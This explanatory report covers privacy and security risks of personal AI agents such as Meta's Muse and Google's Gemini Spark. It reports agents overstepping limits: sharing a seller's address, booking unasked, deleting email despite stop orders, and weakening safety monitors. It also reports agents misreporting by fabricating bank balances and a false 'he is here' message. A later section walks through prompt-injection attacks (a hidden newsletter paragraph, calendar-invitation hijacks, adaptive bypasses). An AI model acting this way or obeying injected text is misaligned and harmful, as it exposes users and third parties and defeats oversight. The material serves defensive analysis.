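Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, reported that people who do not use Muse cannot opt out of its memory. Meta provides controls only to users. If a woman has five friends who use Muse, each friend's agent may keep a page about her, based on a different set of messages. She cannot read or correct these pages, and may not know which friends to ask. The isolation of the VMs helps her because it should keep the five pages from being combined.

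Google says it also processes personal data about non-users, such as a named contact whose email a user asks Gemini to summarise. It asks users to get permission before recording other people in a live conversation with Gemini. Asking every correspondent for permission before connecting a mailbox would be impractical, and few users are likely to try.

Children are the most vulnerable. Meta restricts Muse to adults, but a parent's mailbox can still contain information about their children. Google's example for Spark is a parent whose agent sorts through emails from school, which can include a child's full name, teacher, allergies, timetable and behaviour in class. If an agent keeps a page for every person in a parent's life, it presumably keeps one for each of their children, and it could hold several years of notes on a child before the child is old enough to open an account.

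In TechRadar's *Is Mark Zuckerberg's cute new AI assistant a surveillance trap?* (13 November 2026), AI experts and campaigners for children's digital safety warned that Muse and the Muse Charm, Meta's planned keychain device, create severe risks for children and teenagers. Meta describes Muse as a productivity assistant for people aged 18 and over, but TechRadar thought it looked more like a customisable toy, and compared the Charm to a Tamagotchi, the virtual pet. The article also raised concerns about always-on microphones and ambient recording.

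A toy-like product may attract children despite its age limit. Better age checks could reduce this problem, but they would not stop an always-on microphone in a family home from recording children who never touch the device. Meta had not confirmed a release date for the Charm, so the warnings about it are predictions, but the risk from a parent's mailbox already exists.

### Contextual integrity

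*Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, a 2004 article by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, argues that privacy means information flows only in ways allowed by the setting in which someone shared it. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared, such as confidentiality. This account fits the examples above better than the one behind most privacy settings, which treat information as either private or shared, because the friend who emailed the user did share the information.

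A patient may tell her doctor about a pregnancy, and the doctor may tell a specialist. If the doctor instead tells the patient's employer, only the recipient has changed, but the disclosure breaks the terms on which the patient shared the information. Similarly, an agent that knows about a guest's nut allergy should tell the caterer but not mention it in an email to the guest's manager.

*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) applies the theory to AI memory. Even if the user volunteered a medical detail and switched the memory on, the agent still causes harm if it moves the detail into a setting with different norms. Permissions alone cannot solve this problem, because read access determines whether an agent may open a message, not where the contents may go next. *Beyond Disclosure* also argues that a system should store each piece of information with the limits on its use, and should not retrieve memories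 on relevance alone. For example, a colleague's illness is highly relevant to an email explaining why a project is late, but it may be something the agent should leave out.

The theory depends on people agreeing about what is appropriate. Nearly everyone would object to the email to the employer, but colleagues discuss their operations freely in some offices and never in others. Researchers who test AI models have to decide which flows count as violations, so their results partly reflect their own judgement.

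### Do AI models respect context?

A useful test has to measure two kinds of error. *PrivacyBench* (2025) calls them leakage (revealing a secret to the wrong person) and oversecrecy (withholding it from someone the user trusts). If a test measured only leakage, an agent that refused to write any emails would get a perfect score despite being useless.

AgentDAM, a 2025 benchmark, tested whether agents that browse the web avoid using private details that a task does not need. CIMemories, a benchmark from the same year by Niloofar Mireshghallah, Neal Mangaokar and colleagues, tested models that have a lasting memory of a user. CIMemories found that the rate of violations grew as tasks accumulated, according to *PiSAs* (2026), a later benchmark. Even a small risk per task adds up in a product that people use every day. If an agent had a 2% chance of leaking something in each task, and the tasks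 were independent, the chance of at least one leak over 40 tasks would be about 55%.

Newer models still leak information. *Capable but Careless* (June 2026) tested fifteen agents that operate a person's apps, including some built on leading models. Twelve of them leaked information in more than half of the scenarios. Several of the agents that were best at completing tasks were also among those that leaked most, so greater ability does not seem to reduce leaks. The researchers call the benchmark a stress test, and they used three other AI agents to search for scenarios, so the results probably overstate how often agents leak in ordinary use. They also ran two agents on 50 scenarios in working apps and found the same pattern, but they consider those figures only suggestive.

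*FORGETMENOT* (November 2026) tested Gemini itself. It had Gemini send emails and checked whether they included facts from Gemini's memory that the conversation had not mentioned. Gemini disclosed 59 facts, or 71% of those tested, at least once. The overall leakage rate was lower, at 31.9%, presumably because Gemini often included a fact in one email but left it out of others.

Gemini mostly withheld what the researchers call identifiers, which leaked at a rate of 10%. But it disclosed to recipients a home address, a mother's maiden name (a common answer to bank security questions), a person's immigration status, emergency treatment after a miscarriage, and heavy drinking with blackouts. It also revealed that someone's family had disinherited them after they came out as gay. The researchers describe the test as a proof of concept, and its results for Gemini may not apply to Spark, but it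 shows that a model can disclose such facts without an attacker's involvement.

Developers can reduce these leaks without training a new model. In *Capable but Careless*, the countermeasures cut leakage by 33 to 36 percentage points in runs where the agent engaged with the task, and the agents also became more useful. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) has the agent consider, before it acts, who will receive each piece of information and what they could infer from it. This reduced privacy failures at individual steps by 53 to 80%, but made some models less useful. After a 35-point cut, an agent that had leaked in 60% of difficult scenarios would still leak in about a quarter of them.

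Agents that serve several people at once are harder to fix. *PiSAs* found that none of the arrangements it studied achieved acceptable privacy. Dividing up the agents' information or changing how their memory worked moved the violations elsewhere without eliminating them. The test used invented data, and the violations occurred even though no user was trying to extract secrets. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for another difficult case, in which the risk arises across several sessions and no single session contains the secret.

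*Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes that the software select which memories to give the model based on who the audience is. This would work with any model, and a model cannot leak a memory it was never given. However, the software would need to know who may learn each fact. Muse's person pages reportedly have headings for facts about someone and ways to strengthen the relationship, but none for what that person would want kept from others.

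## How do the agents expose data or cause harm when nobody attacks them?

In tests such as *Capable but Careless*, researchers chose the scenarios in which agents gave away secrets. Muse users, including some Meta employees, have since reported similar problems in ordinary use, with no hacker or trick email involved.

### What Meta's employees reported

For the Reuters investigation *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, published on 18 November, Paul (2026) reviewed more than two dozen internal Meta posts about things Muse had done without being asked. Many of the posts came from a group where employees report problems to the team building the agent.

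One employee had been chatting with Muse about tides and weather for fishing when it added "two bank updates" to its usual message, listing a Capital One balance of $2,722.58 and a Charles Schwab balance of $5,899.57. He wrote that he had never shared a bank account with Muse or discussed banking with it, and he feared it was sending him someone else's information. Other employees got career advice they hadn't asked for, or messages about product orders and a childcare request they knew nothing about.

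*‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) describes an employee whose Muse offered to message a seller about a coffee table in what the employee called "not my conversation". According to *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026), a post about the coffee table raised the possibility of a "cross-account context leak", which would mean that text from one person's account had appeared in another's.

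According to the posts, Muse also gave some employees made-up information about purchases they had supposedly made, and one employee said it booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. The booking differs from the made-up purchases because the agent spent real money. Users may not be able to tell the two apart until they see their card statement.

Another employee was using Muse on her personal phone when it reminded her to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an end-to-end encrypted messaging app. The employee called this "an extreme privacy violation" and wrote that she had not given Muse access to other apps.

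Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts told Reuters that these were "isolated incidents". He said that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations and that Meta had already addressed them. A spokesperson also said that employees test different versions of Muse, with some functions the public does not have, and that this testing is meant to produce such feedback. Some of the faults in the posts may therefore not have reached the public, but Reuters reproduced the Signal reminder with people outside Meta. A state investigation followed the report.

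### A leak between accounts, or fabricated output?

A leak would be the more serious finding. Each Muse user has a separate VM, but the VM sends text out for the model to process, presumably on servers that handle requests from many people. If those servers returned an answer to the wrong VM, one user would see part of another's conversation even though nobody had broken into either machine. OpenAI had a similar fault in March 2023, when a bug in a software library showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. Antipov (2026) notes in *Самый защищённый мессенджер не спас от ИИ* that in early November 2026 Meta disclosed flaws that had exposed the conversations of employees testing Muse.

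The other explanation came from an engineer on Meta's Superintelligence team, who told the feedback group in early November that Muse has built-in prompts to engage users between sessions and appeared to be making up messages in response. The software runs the model when the user has said nothing and prompts it for a message, so the model may produce an update even when there is no real news to report. The engineer said the made-up messages "bias towards the most uncomfortable topics", such as finances and security, and that Muse had also given people updates on their Bitcoin balances.

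The exact figures in the bank message do not help to decide between these explanations, because a language model can write $2,722.58 as easily as "about $3,000". The employee never connected a bank, but that is consistent with both explanations.

The topics of the messages are better evidence. If Muse were passing on random pieces of other people's conversations, most would probably concern shopping, travel and appointments, because people often use it for those. Repeated messages about money and security look more like reasons a model generated to interrupt someone. This argument depends on the engineer's description of the cases, which outsiders cannot check.

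The coffee table fits the explanation less well, because it is a dull subject and Muse seemed to be in the middle of someone's negotiation. According to a passage from the Reuters investigation that Waldvogel (2026) quoted on social media, many of the messages read as replies to queries the users had never submitted. Misdelivered answers would read that way, but invented ones might too. Chat models learn mostly from conversations in which they reply to somebody, so a model that starts without a question may write as though it had received one.

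Meta could settle much of this by searching its records for the same text in another user's conversation. Reuters could not, and said it was unable to establish whether Muse was revealing other people's data or making it up. Ma goes further than Reuters, writing that the messages "were confirmed as hallucinations". Ma relies on the Meta engineer's explanation, but Roberts claimed only that "many" of the messages were hallucinations. Fabrication is the more likely explanation for the bank balances, but nobody outside Meta can rule out a leak in some of the other cases.

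A third possibility is that some surprising messages contain genuine information belonging to the user, which the agent got from a source the user did not know it could read. One of the employees who had received unsolicited chats about apps he had not connected found that Muse could read the notifications on his Android phone.

Fabricated output can still do harm. Someone who believes a false account balance may spend money they do not have, and a false warning about a child's account could upset a family. Frequent fabrications also make real leaks harder to spot, because users and engineers get used to dismissing strange messages.

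### How Muse read Signal messages without breaking encryption

Reuters told staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society, about the employee's Signal reminder. Together they asked Muse to read Signal messages on several operating systems, and it did so on an Android phone and an Apple laptop. In both cases it bypassed Meta's Connector tool, where users choose which services to link, and relied on device permissions from its initial setup.

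On Android, Muse read Signal messages through notifications. When the sister's message arrives, Signal decrypts it and sends Android a notification that normally includes the sender's name and the start of the message. Android shows the notification on the screen and makes it available to any app with permission to read notifications. Because this text is already decrypted, Muse does not need Signal's encryption keys.

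On the Mac, Muse combined two permissions, accessibility access and screen capture. Accessibility access lets an app inspect and control the windows of other apps. It exists mainly so that people with disabilities can operate a computer through other software, such as a program that reads the screen aloud. Screen capture gives an app a picture of whatever is on display, and a model can read the text in the picture. An agent with both permissions can open a conversation and read it much as the user would.

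Roberts said Muse can access other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. According to Ma, a Meta spokesperson said that any Android app can request notification access but users must opt in, and that Mac users must confirm accessibility and screen recording in settings after clicking "allow". This conflicts somewhat with the Meta employee's statement that Muse had notification access by default. The two accounts may describe different versions of the app, or the employee may have granted access during setup and forgotten.

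Even if every user opted in, they gave Muse access to their notifications, not to Signal specifically. Someone might allow notification access so that the assistant can warn them about a delayed flight, but the same permission covers messages from a sister, a doctor or an employer. A user who later checks the list of connected services will not find Signal, and may reasonably conclude that Muse cannot read their Signal messages. In the passage Waldvogel quoted, Reuters wrote that Meta was interpreting users' permissions "broadly", an approach that had brought it criticism and large fines before.

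End-to-end encryption protects a message in transit but not once it appears on the recipient's screen. Someone looking over the recipient's shoulder could always read it there, and spyware could copy it. Now millions of people, with good reason, install software that can also read messages on the screen and that sends some of what it reads to a company's data centre.

The sender has little control over this. The employee's sister may have chosen Signal to keep Meta from reading her messages, but one permission on the employee's phone was enough to expose them to Meta. Signal's disappearing messages would not necessarily help, because the timer deletes the message from Signal but not from an agent's notes.

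Signal users can reduce the risk by setting notifications to hide the sender's name and the message. The agent then learns only that a message has arrived. Users lose the preview, and senders have to rely on recipients to change the setting.

#### The iPhone result and Apple's changes

The same requests failed on an iPhone, probably because Apple generally does not let ordinary iPhone apps read the notifications or windows of other apps. Bot Mutiny's *Muse reached Signal text through device permissions* (2026) limits its findings to the setup the testers used and makes no guarantee about later versions. Apple's restriction also prevents an agent on an iPhone from helping with apps that have no connector.

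Apple changed the Mac's access rules in the week of the Reuters report, after an Inc. Magazine columnist accused Muse of reading private chats in the Messages app on his computer. According to Bot Mutiny, the update restricted access through the accessibility tools and added permissions specifically for agents. The Mac test therefore shows how Muse worked before the update. Bot Mutiny also reports that Apple was testing more specific Mac permissions, but that these did not revoke access users had already approved. Anyone who set up an agent on a Mac earlier would need to check the old permissions themselves.

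The update did nothing about Android notifications. There, Google controls what permissions exist and how clearly the phone explains them.

#### Signal's response

On 20 November, Signal announced that it would block screenshots of its app by default on iOS 27, and on Android whenever it detects an AI assistant trying to capture the screen. Its president, Meredith Whittaker, called agents built into operating systems "an existential threat to Signal". Bot Mutiny's *Signal Restricts Screenshots to Block OS AI Agents* (2026) reports that Signal named Google's Gemini Intelligence and the Onscreen Awareness feature in Apple's Siri AI, so the concern extends beyond Muse to features that come with the phone. Signal took a similar step in 2025 against Microsoft's Recall, which captured what was on a Windows 11 screen.

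In *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, an article for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Klosowski (2026) welcomed the change as a useful barrier and noted that users only need to update the app. The protection also blocks screenshots that people want for their own reasons, such as keeping evidence of a threat. Users can turn it off, but Signal warns that this may expose their contacts' messages as well as their own.

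Whittaker called the fix "incomplete" because an agent may still reach Signal content through the device's file system. Blocking screenshots also does not stop an agent from reaching messages through notifications, as Muse did on Android. Antipov reports that Whittaker wants apps to have a technical way to refuse access to AI agents. If phone makers provided one, Signal could protect the text of a message wherever the phone displays it, without having to find and block each new route itself.

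### An address, a keyboard and a buyer outside

In Toronto in late September, Muse sold a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace for Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer, without Robb knowing that anyone wanted to buy it. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) recounts the exchange as the Guardian reported it. A buyer named Usman asked whether the keyboard was still available, and Muse immediately said yes. Muse and Usman agreed on a price, and Muse sent him Robb's address.

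Several hours later Usman reached the building with his wife and daughter and wrote that he was there. Muse falsely answered that Robb was there too, and Usman left after waiting 20 minutes. An hour later Muse apologized in Robb's name, saying he had "got tied up". Robb found out about all of this the next day. Usman told the Guardian he had thought he was talking to Robb throughout.

Robb had entered his address as the pickup location, but he says he never gave Muse permission to share it with buyers. He also says Muse accepted low offers without asking him. *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a standing setting let Muse answer Marketplace messages, and that Robb expected it to ask again before anyone visited. Meta responded that Muse usually asks for permission, according to *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a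 Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026).

The setting allowed Muse to reply, and everything it did was a reply. "Yes, it is available" and "here is where I live" go through the same chat, but a person would treat them very differently. Axios reported at the launch that Meta had designed Muse to seek approval for more sensitive actions and to go ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user had already authorised. This works only if the system can recognise that the fourth message in a friendly chat has become sensitive.

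Muse fabricated the claim that Robb was at home and sent it to a stranger who had Robb's address, which is more dangerous than fabricating a bank balance. Usman only wanted a keyboard, but the same two messages could have sent someone with worse intentions to Robb's door. Usman also lost an evening to an agent he had never agreed to deal with, and none of his own privacy settings could have prevented that.

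Muse later wrote, "I never asked for consent." This matches Robb's account, but it explains little about why Muse failed to ask. Language models tend to answer complaints with plausible confessions, whether or not they have any record of what caused the mistake.

### The agent that deleted Summer Yue's email

In February 2026, seven months before Muse's launch, an OpenClaw agent deleted email belonging to Summer Yue. She is a director of alignment at Meta, which means that her job is to make AI systems do what people intend. In her account on X, Yue wrote that she had asked the agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to. It began deleting messages anyway. She told it to stop from her phone, but it carried on, and she had to run to the Mac mini on which it was operating. (Axios describes the loss as files from her Mac,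 while Yue wrote about her inbox.)

Yue attributed the failure to compaction. When the text that the model rereads at each step gets too long, the software replaces the older part with a summary. Yue's inbox was large enough to trigger this, and her instruction to wait was in the older part. By her account, the agent lost the instruction but kept working on the inbox.

She had used the same instructions for weeks on a small test inbox without trouble. The test was sensible, but it could not have revealed this fault because the small inbox never filled the model's context window. Many people will likewise try an agent on a few harmless messages before connecting their main account.

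The deeper problem was that the rule existed only as text. With read-only access, the agent could have lost the instruction and still been unable to delete anything. Software outside the model could also have held each deletion until Yue confirmed it. Her attempts to stop the agent by chat had the same weakness, because a message saying "stop" is also text that the model has to interpret. Shutting down the program works regardless of how the model interprets the message. Muse and Spark don't run on the user's own machine, so users depend on the stop controls that Meta and Google provide.

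Yue knew far more about how agents fail than almost any customer will, so her case is a good reason to doubt that educating users would be enough to solve the problem.

### How often does this happen?

The known cases do not show how often these faults occur. Two dozen posts is a small number, but only Meta knows how many employees were using Muse, how many messages it sent them and how many faults they did not report. Employees who test a product look for faults and have a place to post them, while a member of the public who receives a strange message about childcare may just delete it.

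"Isolated incidents" can still affect many people when a product is this widely used. Meta has disclosed that around a quarter of those who set up Muse accounts return each day. With 11 million accounts, that is about 2.75 million people. If one in 100,000 of them received an invented or misdirected message, that would be nearly 30 people a day. An unwanted booking or a disclosed address could be much rarer and still happen every week.

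Laboratory tests do give rates, but for a narrower set of behaviors. The leakage rate that *FORGETMENOT* found for Gemini, for example, covers only what went into emails, so it is little help in estimating how often an agent books the wrong hotel or deletes a folder. To measure that, a company would have to count the actions its agent takes and report what share of them users reversed or complained about, with purchases, deletions and messages to other people listed separately. Meta and Google could collect and publish these figures, and users would learn more from them than from a general assurance that incidents are isolated.

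Agents overstep in other settings too. Paul points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed cases in which their agents hacked other companies or weakened the systems that monitor them. OpenAI said in October 2026 that two of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. It suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. Anthropic's models broke into real systems during security tests. The company concluded in September that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. These agents had much more technical freedom than a shopping assistant, but the OpenAI cases resemble the keyboard sale because an agent treated permission for one thing as permission for another.

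The Reuters findings concern only Muse and are not evidence that Gemini Spark fails in the same way. Some of the conditions behind those failures also apply to Spark. It can change its user's files while nobody is watching, and a long task could exceed what its model can process at once, as Yue's did. How well Spark handles these conditions depends on how Google's software preserves the user's instructions and which actions it blocks independently of the model.

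Vishal Shah, Meta's vice-president of AI products, told Reuters at the September launch that the company had delayed Muse in April to make it more secure, and that the extra work let it "hit the minimum bar we needed", according to Paul. A security review limited to looking for intruders would have missed most of the failures that employees later described, because the agent was using access it already had.

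## How can an email or web page take over an agent?

An outsider can take over an agent by putting instructions where it will read them. This is called prompt injection, and NIST, the US standards agency, also calls it agent hijacking. An attacker can use it to cause failures like those that happened unintentionally when Muse gave out Matt Robb's address and an OpenClaw agent deleted Summer Yue's email. The attacker doesn't need the user's password or a bug in the phone's software. If the agent reads the user's mail, the attacker may need only the user's email address.

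### Why a model obeys the wrong person

An agent's model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email as one continuous text. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give their rules the most weight and text from tools the least. This usually works, but the training only gives the model a tendency to follow that ranking, and a cleverly written message can overcome it, for example by imitating the developer's rules.

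The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases, as he recalls in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and the website runs it as though its own programmer had written it. Programmers largely solved that problem by sending the website's own commands to the database separately from the text users type. Language models have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from information, because both are written in ordinary sentences and the model works out what to do from their meaning.

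A lot of useful email consists of instructions, so training a model to ignore every instruction in an email would not help much. For example, a parent may want the agent to deal with a school's request to return a form by Friday. The agent has to distinguish requests its user would want it to handle from requests that serve a stranger, and the wording can be almost the same.

This kind of attack predates today's personal agents. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced "indirect" prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text for a model to retrieve later instead of prompting the model directly. In a jailbreak, users themselves try to get a model to break its maker's rules. The researchers showed that when Microsoft's Bing chatbot read the web page a user had open, it could follow instructions on the page that the user couldn't see. They compared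 processing untrusted text to running a stranger's program. They also warned about assistants that read email, have access to personal data and can send messages, a description that fits Muse and Gemini Spark.

### From an incoming email to data leaving

Suppose a woman asks her agent every morning to summarise her new mail, and a burglar wants to know when she will be away. He sends her a newsletter that appears to come from a garden centre. He adds a paragraph in white letters on a white background, where he writes that handling the newsletter routinely includes looking up her next hotel booking and passing on the details.

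The agent's software fetches the new messages and gives their text to the model. The text usually loses its colours, so the hidden paragraph looks like any other. If the attack works, the model responds by requesting a search of the mailbox for hotel bookings. The software runs the search, because the user has allowed the agent to search her mail, and adds the hotel's confirmation to the text the model reads. The model then uses the email tool to send the burglar the hotel's name and the dates. It also finishes the summary, which mentions an offer on spring bulbs.

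The mail provider receives ordinary requests from an authorised account, so nothing in this sequence looks like a break-in to it. The user sees the summary she asked for.

Refusing the agent permission to send mail might not have protected her. A web address can carry data, because everything after the site's name goes to whoever runs the site. An agent with a browser could put the dates in an address and open it. Other ways for data to get out that Willison lists include loading an image and showing the user a link to click.

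The attack can fail at several points. A spam filter might catch the newsletter, the model might ignore the paragraph, or a program outside the model, such as Meta's Sentinel, might block the outgoing message. But the attacker loses almost nothing if it fails. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives a similar example and points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes instead of choosing a victim.

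### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent that has all three can be tricked into stealing its user's data. In the newsletter attack, these were the private booking, the stranger's email and the outgoing message, and the attack would have failed if any one of them had been missing.

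Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which credits Willison's idea as an inspiration, turns it into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state (for example, delete a file) or communicate externally.

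An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs another reliable way to check them.

Meta's third property is broader than Willison's. His trifecta covers only data theft, while Meta's rule also covers an email that gets an agent to empty a folder or make a purchase without sending any data to the attacker. The difference matters for personal agents because their makers advertise them for their ability to act in a user's accounts.

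An inbox agent has all three properties by design. Meta works through an imaginary one called Email-Bot and gives a way of removing each property:

- **Remove A.** The agent reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends. It would then miss most airlines, schools and shops, and a friend can still forward a stranger's text or lose control of an account.
- **Remove B.** The agent has no access to sensitive data, for instance because it runs in a test environment. That is safe but useless to someone who wants help with their mail.
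- **Remove C.** The agent sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. The user keeps the summaries and gives up some speed.

For most people, removing C is the most practical option, as long as the restriction covers the browser as well as outgoing mail. For a travel assistant, Meta suggests asking the user to confirm every booking or payment and preventing the agent from visiting web addresses it has constructed itself.

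Meta published the rule ten months before it launched Muse. Muse has all three properties, so it needs supervision under Meta's own rule, and its requests for approval are meant to provide some. But Meta admitted in 2025 that the rule is a poor fit for background processes, where asking a person is "disruptive or ineffective", and background work is one of the main attractions of both Muse and Spark. Meta also warned that users may confirm a warning without reading it, and that the rule doesn't address an agent's own mistakes.

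### The calendar invitations that controlled Gemini

The best-documented attacks on a personal assistant used Google Calendar. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) described 14 attack scenarios against Gemini's web and mobile apps and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant. The researchers experimented only on their own accounts, but they used the same products as Google's customers.

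In most of the attacks, the researchers wrote instructions into the title of a meeting invitation and sent it to the victim. The invitation had no effect until the victim asked Gemini about the week's events and the model read the title along with the real appointments. The instructions were often to wait until the victim said something ordinary, such as "thanks", and then act.

The delay got around one of Google's protections. Gemini had a coordinating model that assigned work to specialised agents, such as those for the calendar and the home. Google did not let the calendar agent start the home agent directly. But the calendar agent's output went back to the coordinator, which could start any agent, so the planted instructions took effect on the next turn.

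The researchers used this to delete calendar events, turn on a boiler and open the windows of a flat. On Android phones, where Gemini could also launch other apps, they got it to start a Zoom call that streamed video of the victim and to open a web page that revealed the phone's approximate location. In another attack, Gemini sent the titles of six meetings to an outside server by putting them in a web address.

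Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical, largely because the attacks were easy to carry out. An attacker needed a laptop and the victim's email address, but no expertise in machine learning. Users can set Google Calendar to add invitations automatically only from people they know. That keeps out strangers' invitations, but someone who wants to track a user's location or get into their home may well be someone they know, such as a spouse, a boss or a former friend.

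The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to prepare its defences. Google later said it had added more user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers (models that label text as suspicious or harmless) to detect prompt injection. Its statement called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working on Google's products.

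Nassi and colleagues estimated that a good combination of defences would lower the risks to between very low and medium. They reached this estimate without attacking the repaired system, by assuming that an attacker would then need advanced knowledge of AI, a cluster of specialised processors and months of preparation. Research published later in 2025 made that assumption look optimistic.

### Defences that failed when attackers adapted

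Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks, but a real attacker who fails can change the message and try again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and the rest against prompt injection, with attacks that adapted in this way. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations had mostly reported success rates near zero.

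For prompt injection, their main automated method had a language model propose variations of an attack, keep those that came closest to working and vary them again. They tried it on several kinds of defence:

- **Extra wording in the prompt.** One defence marked the outside text so that the model could recognise it as untrusted, and another repeated the user's request after that text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive ones more than 95%.
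- **Training on known attacks.** The success rate against a model called Meta SecAlign rose from 2% to 96%.
- **Filters that look for suspicious text.** Attacks got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time, including Google's Model Armor and PromptGuard, which is one of Meta's. The fourth let through 71%.
- **Hidden checks.** A defence called MELON runs the task a second time without the user's request and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. The attack succeeded 76% of the time, and 95% once the attacker knew how the check worked.

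One common trick was to present the malicious step as something the agent had to do before it could complete the user's task. Reminding the agent of the user's request does not help, because the agent takes the malicious step to fulfil that request.

The researchers held an online contest with more than 500 participants, who together found successful attacks for every scenario in a selected set. The automated search succeeded on 69% of the same scenarios.

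These attackers had advantages that a criminal emailing a stranger would usually lack. They could make many attempts and, when attacking filters, could see the filter's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against crude attacks. Their results apply only to the kinds of defence they tested, nearly all of which rely on a model recognising or resisting a bad instruction.

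Other researchers put the limits in ordinary software. In CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, one model plans the task from the user's request alone. A second model reads outside text but cannot use tools, and conventional software checks where each piece of data may go. This approach is sounder because an email's wording cannot change the software's checks. It is also less flexible, since many tasks depend on an email's contents. Willison notes that such designs are for developers and do not help users who combine tools themselves.

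### How often attacks succeed in 2026

The attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wants, has fallen a long way for the best models. As a starting point, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a large public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models in 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of the time, and at least once against every model. The rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

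Gray Swan, the security company behind the competition, has since turned the attacks that worked across several models into a benchmark. The benchmark measures the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts. The September 2026 results below come from Anthropic's system card, and the July results come from a chart that security expert Bruce Schneier discussed in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

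| Model | Results from | Within 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | September | not given | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | July | not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 3.1% | 20.0% |

Most of the other models in the September results were between 24% and 53% within 15 attempts.

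Opus 5 appears twice because its rate more than doubled between the two reports. Gray Swan updated the benchmark in between, and Anthropic's September results cover nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, so the July and September figures are not directly comparable. Muse Spark's result might be worse on the later test.

The table also covers models rather than finished products, which have other protections. Muse Spark is the model behind Muse, but the July test came before Muse's launch and did not include Sentinel. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their specific safeguards against prompt injection, while the other companies' public services may have had some switched on. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public contest to find prompt injections that work against complete agents as companies deploy them. Reflection is co-sponsoring the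 contest with other AI developers.

OpenAI's own tests gave a result similar to Gray Swan's single-attempt figure. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other material succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Personal agents face this kind of attack. Attacks that came directly from the user succeeded only about 0.05% of the time.

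#### Stronger attackers

Anthropic also reports tests with an attacker that learns, because a benchmark of recorded attacks has the weakness that Nasr and colleagues identified. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. An improved version of this attacker succeeded in 57% of its attempts against Fable 5.1, and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. With Anthropic's additional safeguards, it succeeded in 13% of attempts, but still at least once in 36 scenarios. All the successes without the additional safeguards came after Anthropic's system had passed the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, which it does when a cybersecurity filter is triggered. A user may therefore be relying on a weaker model than the one named on the product.

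Attacks succeeded much less often in other kinds of work. When Fable 5.1 controlled a computer through its screen, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts. In 110 web-browsing scenarios, recorded attacks succeeded in 2.6% of attempts without safeguards and in none with Anthropic's strongest safeguards. The browsing test is closest to what a personal agent does, so its results are encouraging.

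Anthropic thinks the coding test makes attacks unrealistically easy, because real attackers don't know how the target is set up and risk being detected if they keep trying. This argument is weaker for a mass-market agent, because anyone can open a free Muse account, connect a spare mailbox and practice an attack there before sending it to other people. The victims couldn't detect this practice, although Meta could.

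Google DeepMind researchers reached a similar conclusion about their company's models. By autumn 2026, attacks carried over from Gray Swan's competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models. This does not necessarily mean that the problem was nearly solved, because a model may refuse to steal data when it recognises theft but still follow a stranger's instructions when they seem harmless. To test for this, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) used 100 invented scenarios in which the attacker's goal was harmless and unrelated to the user's task. In one, a user booked a tutoring session, and the planted text tried to get the model to record health readings as well.

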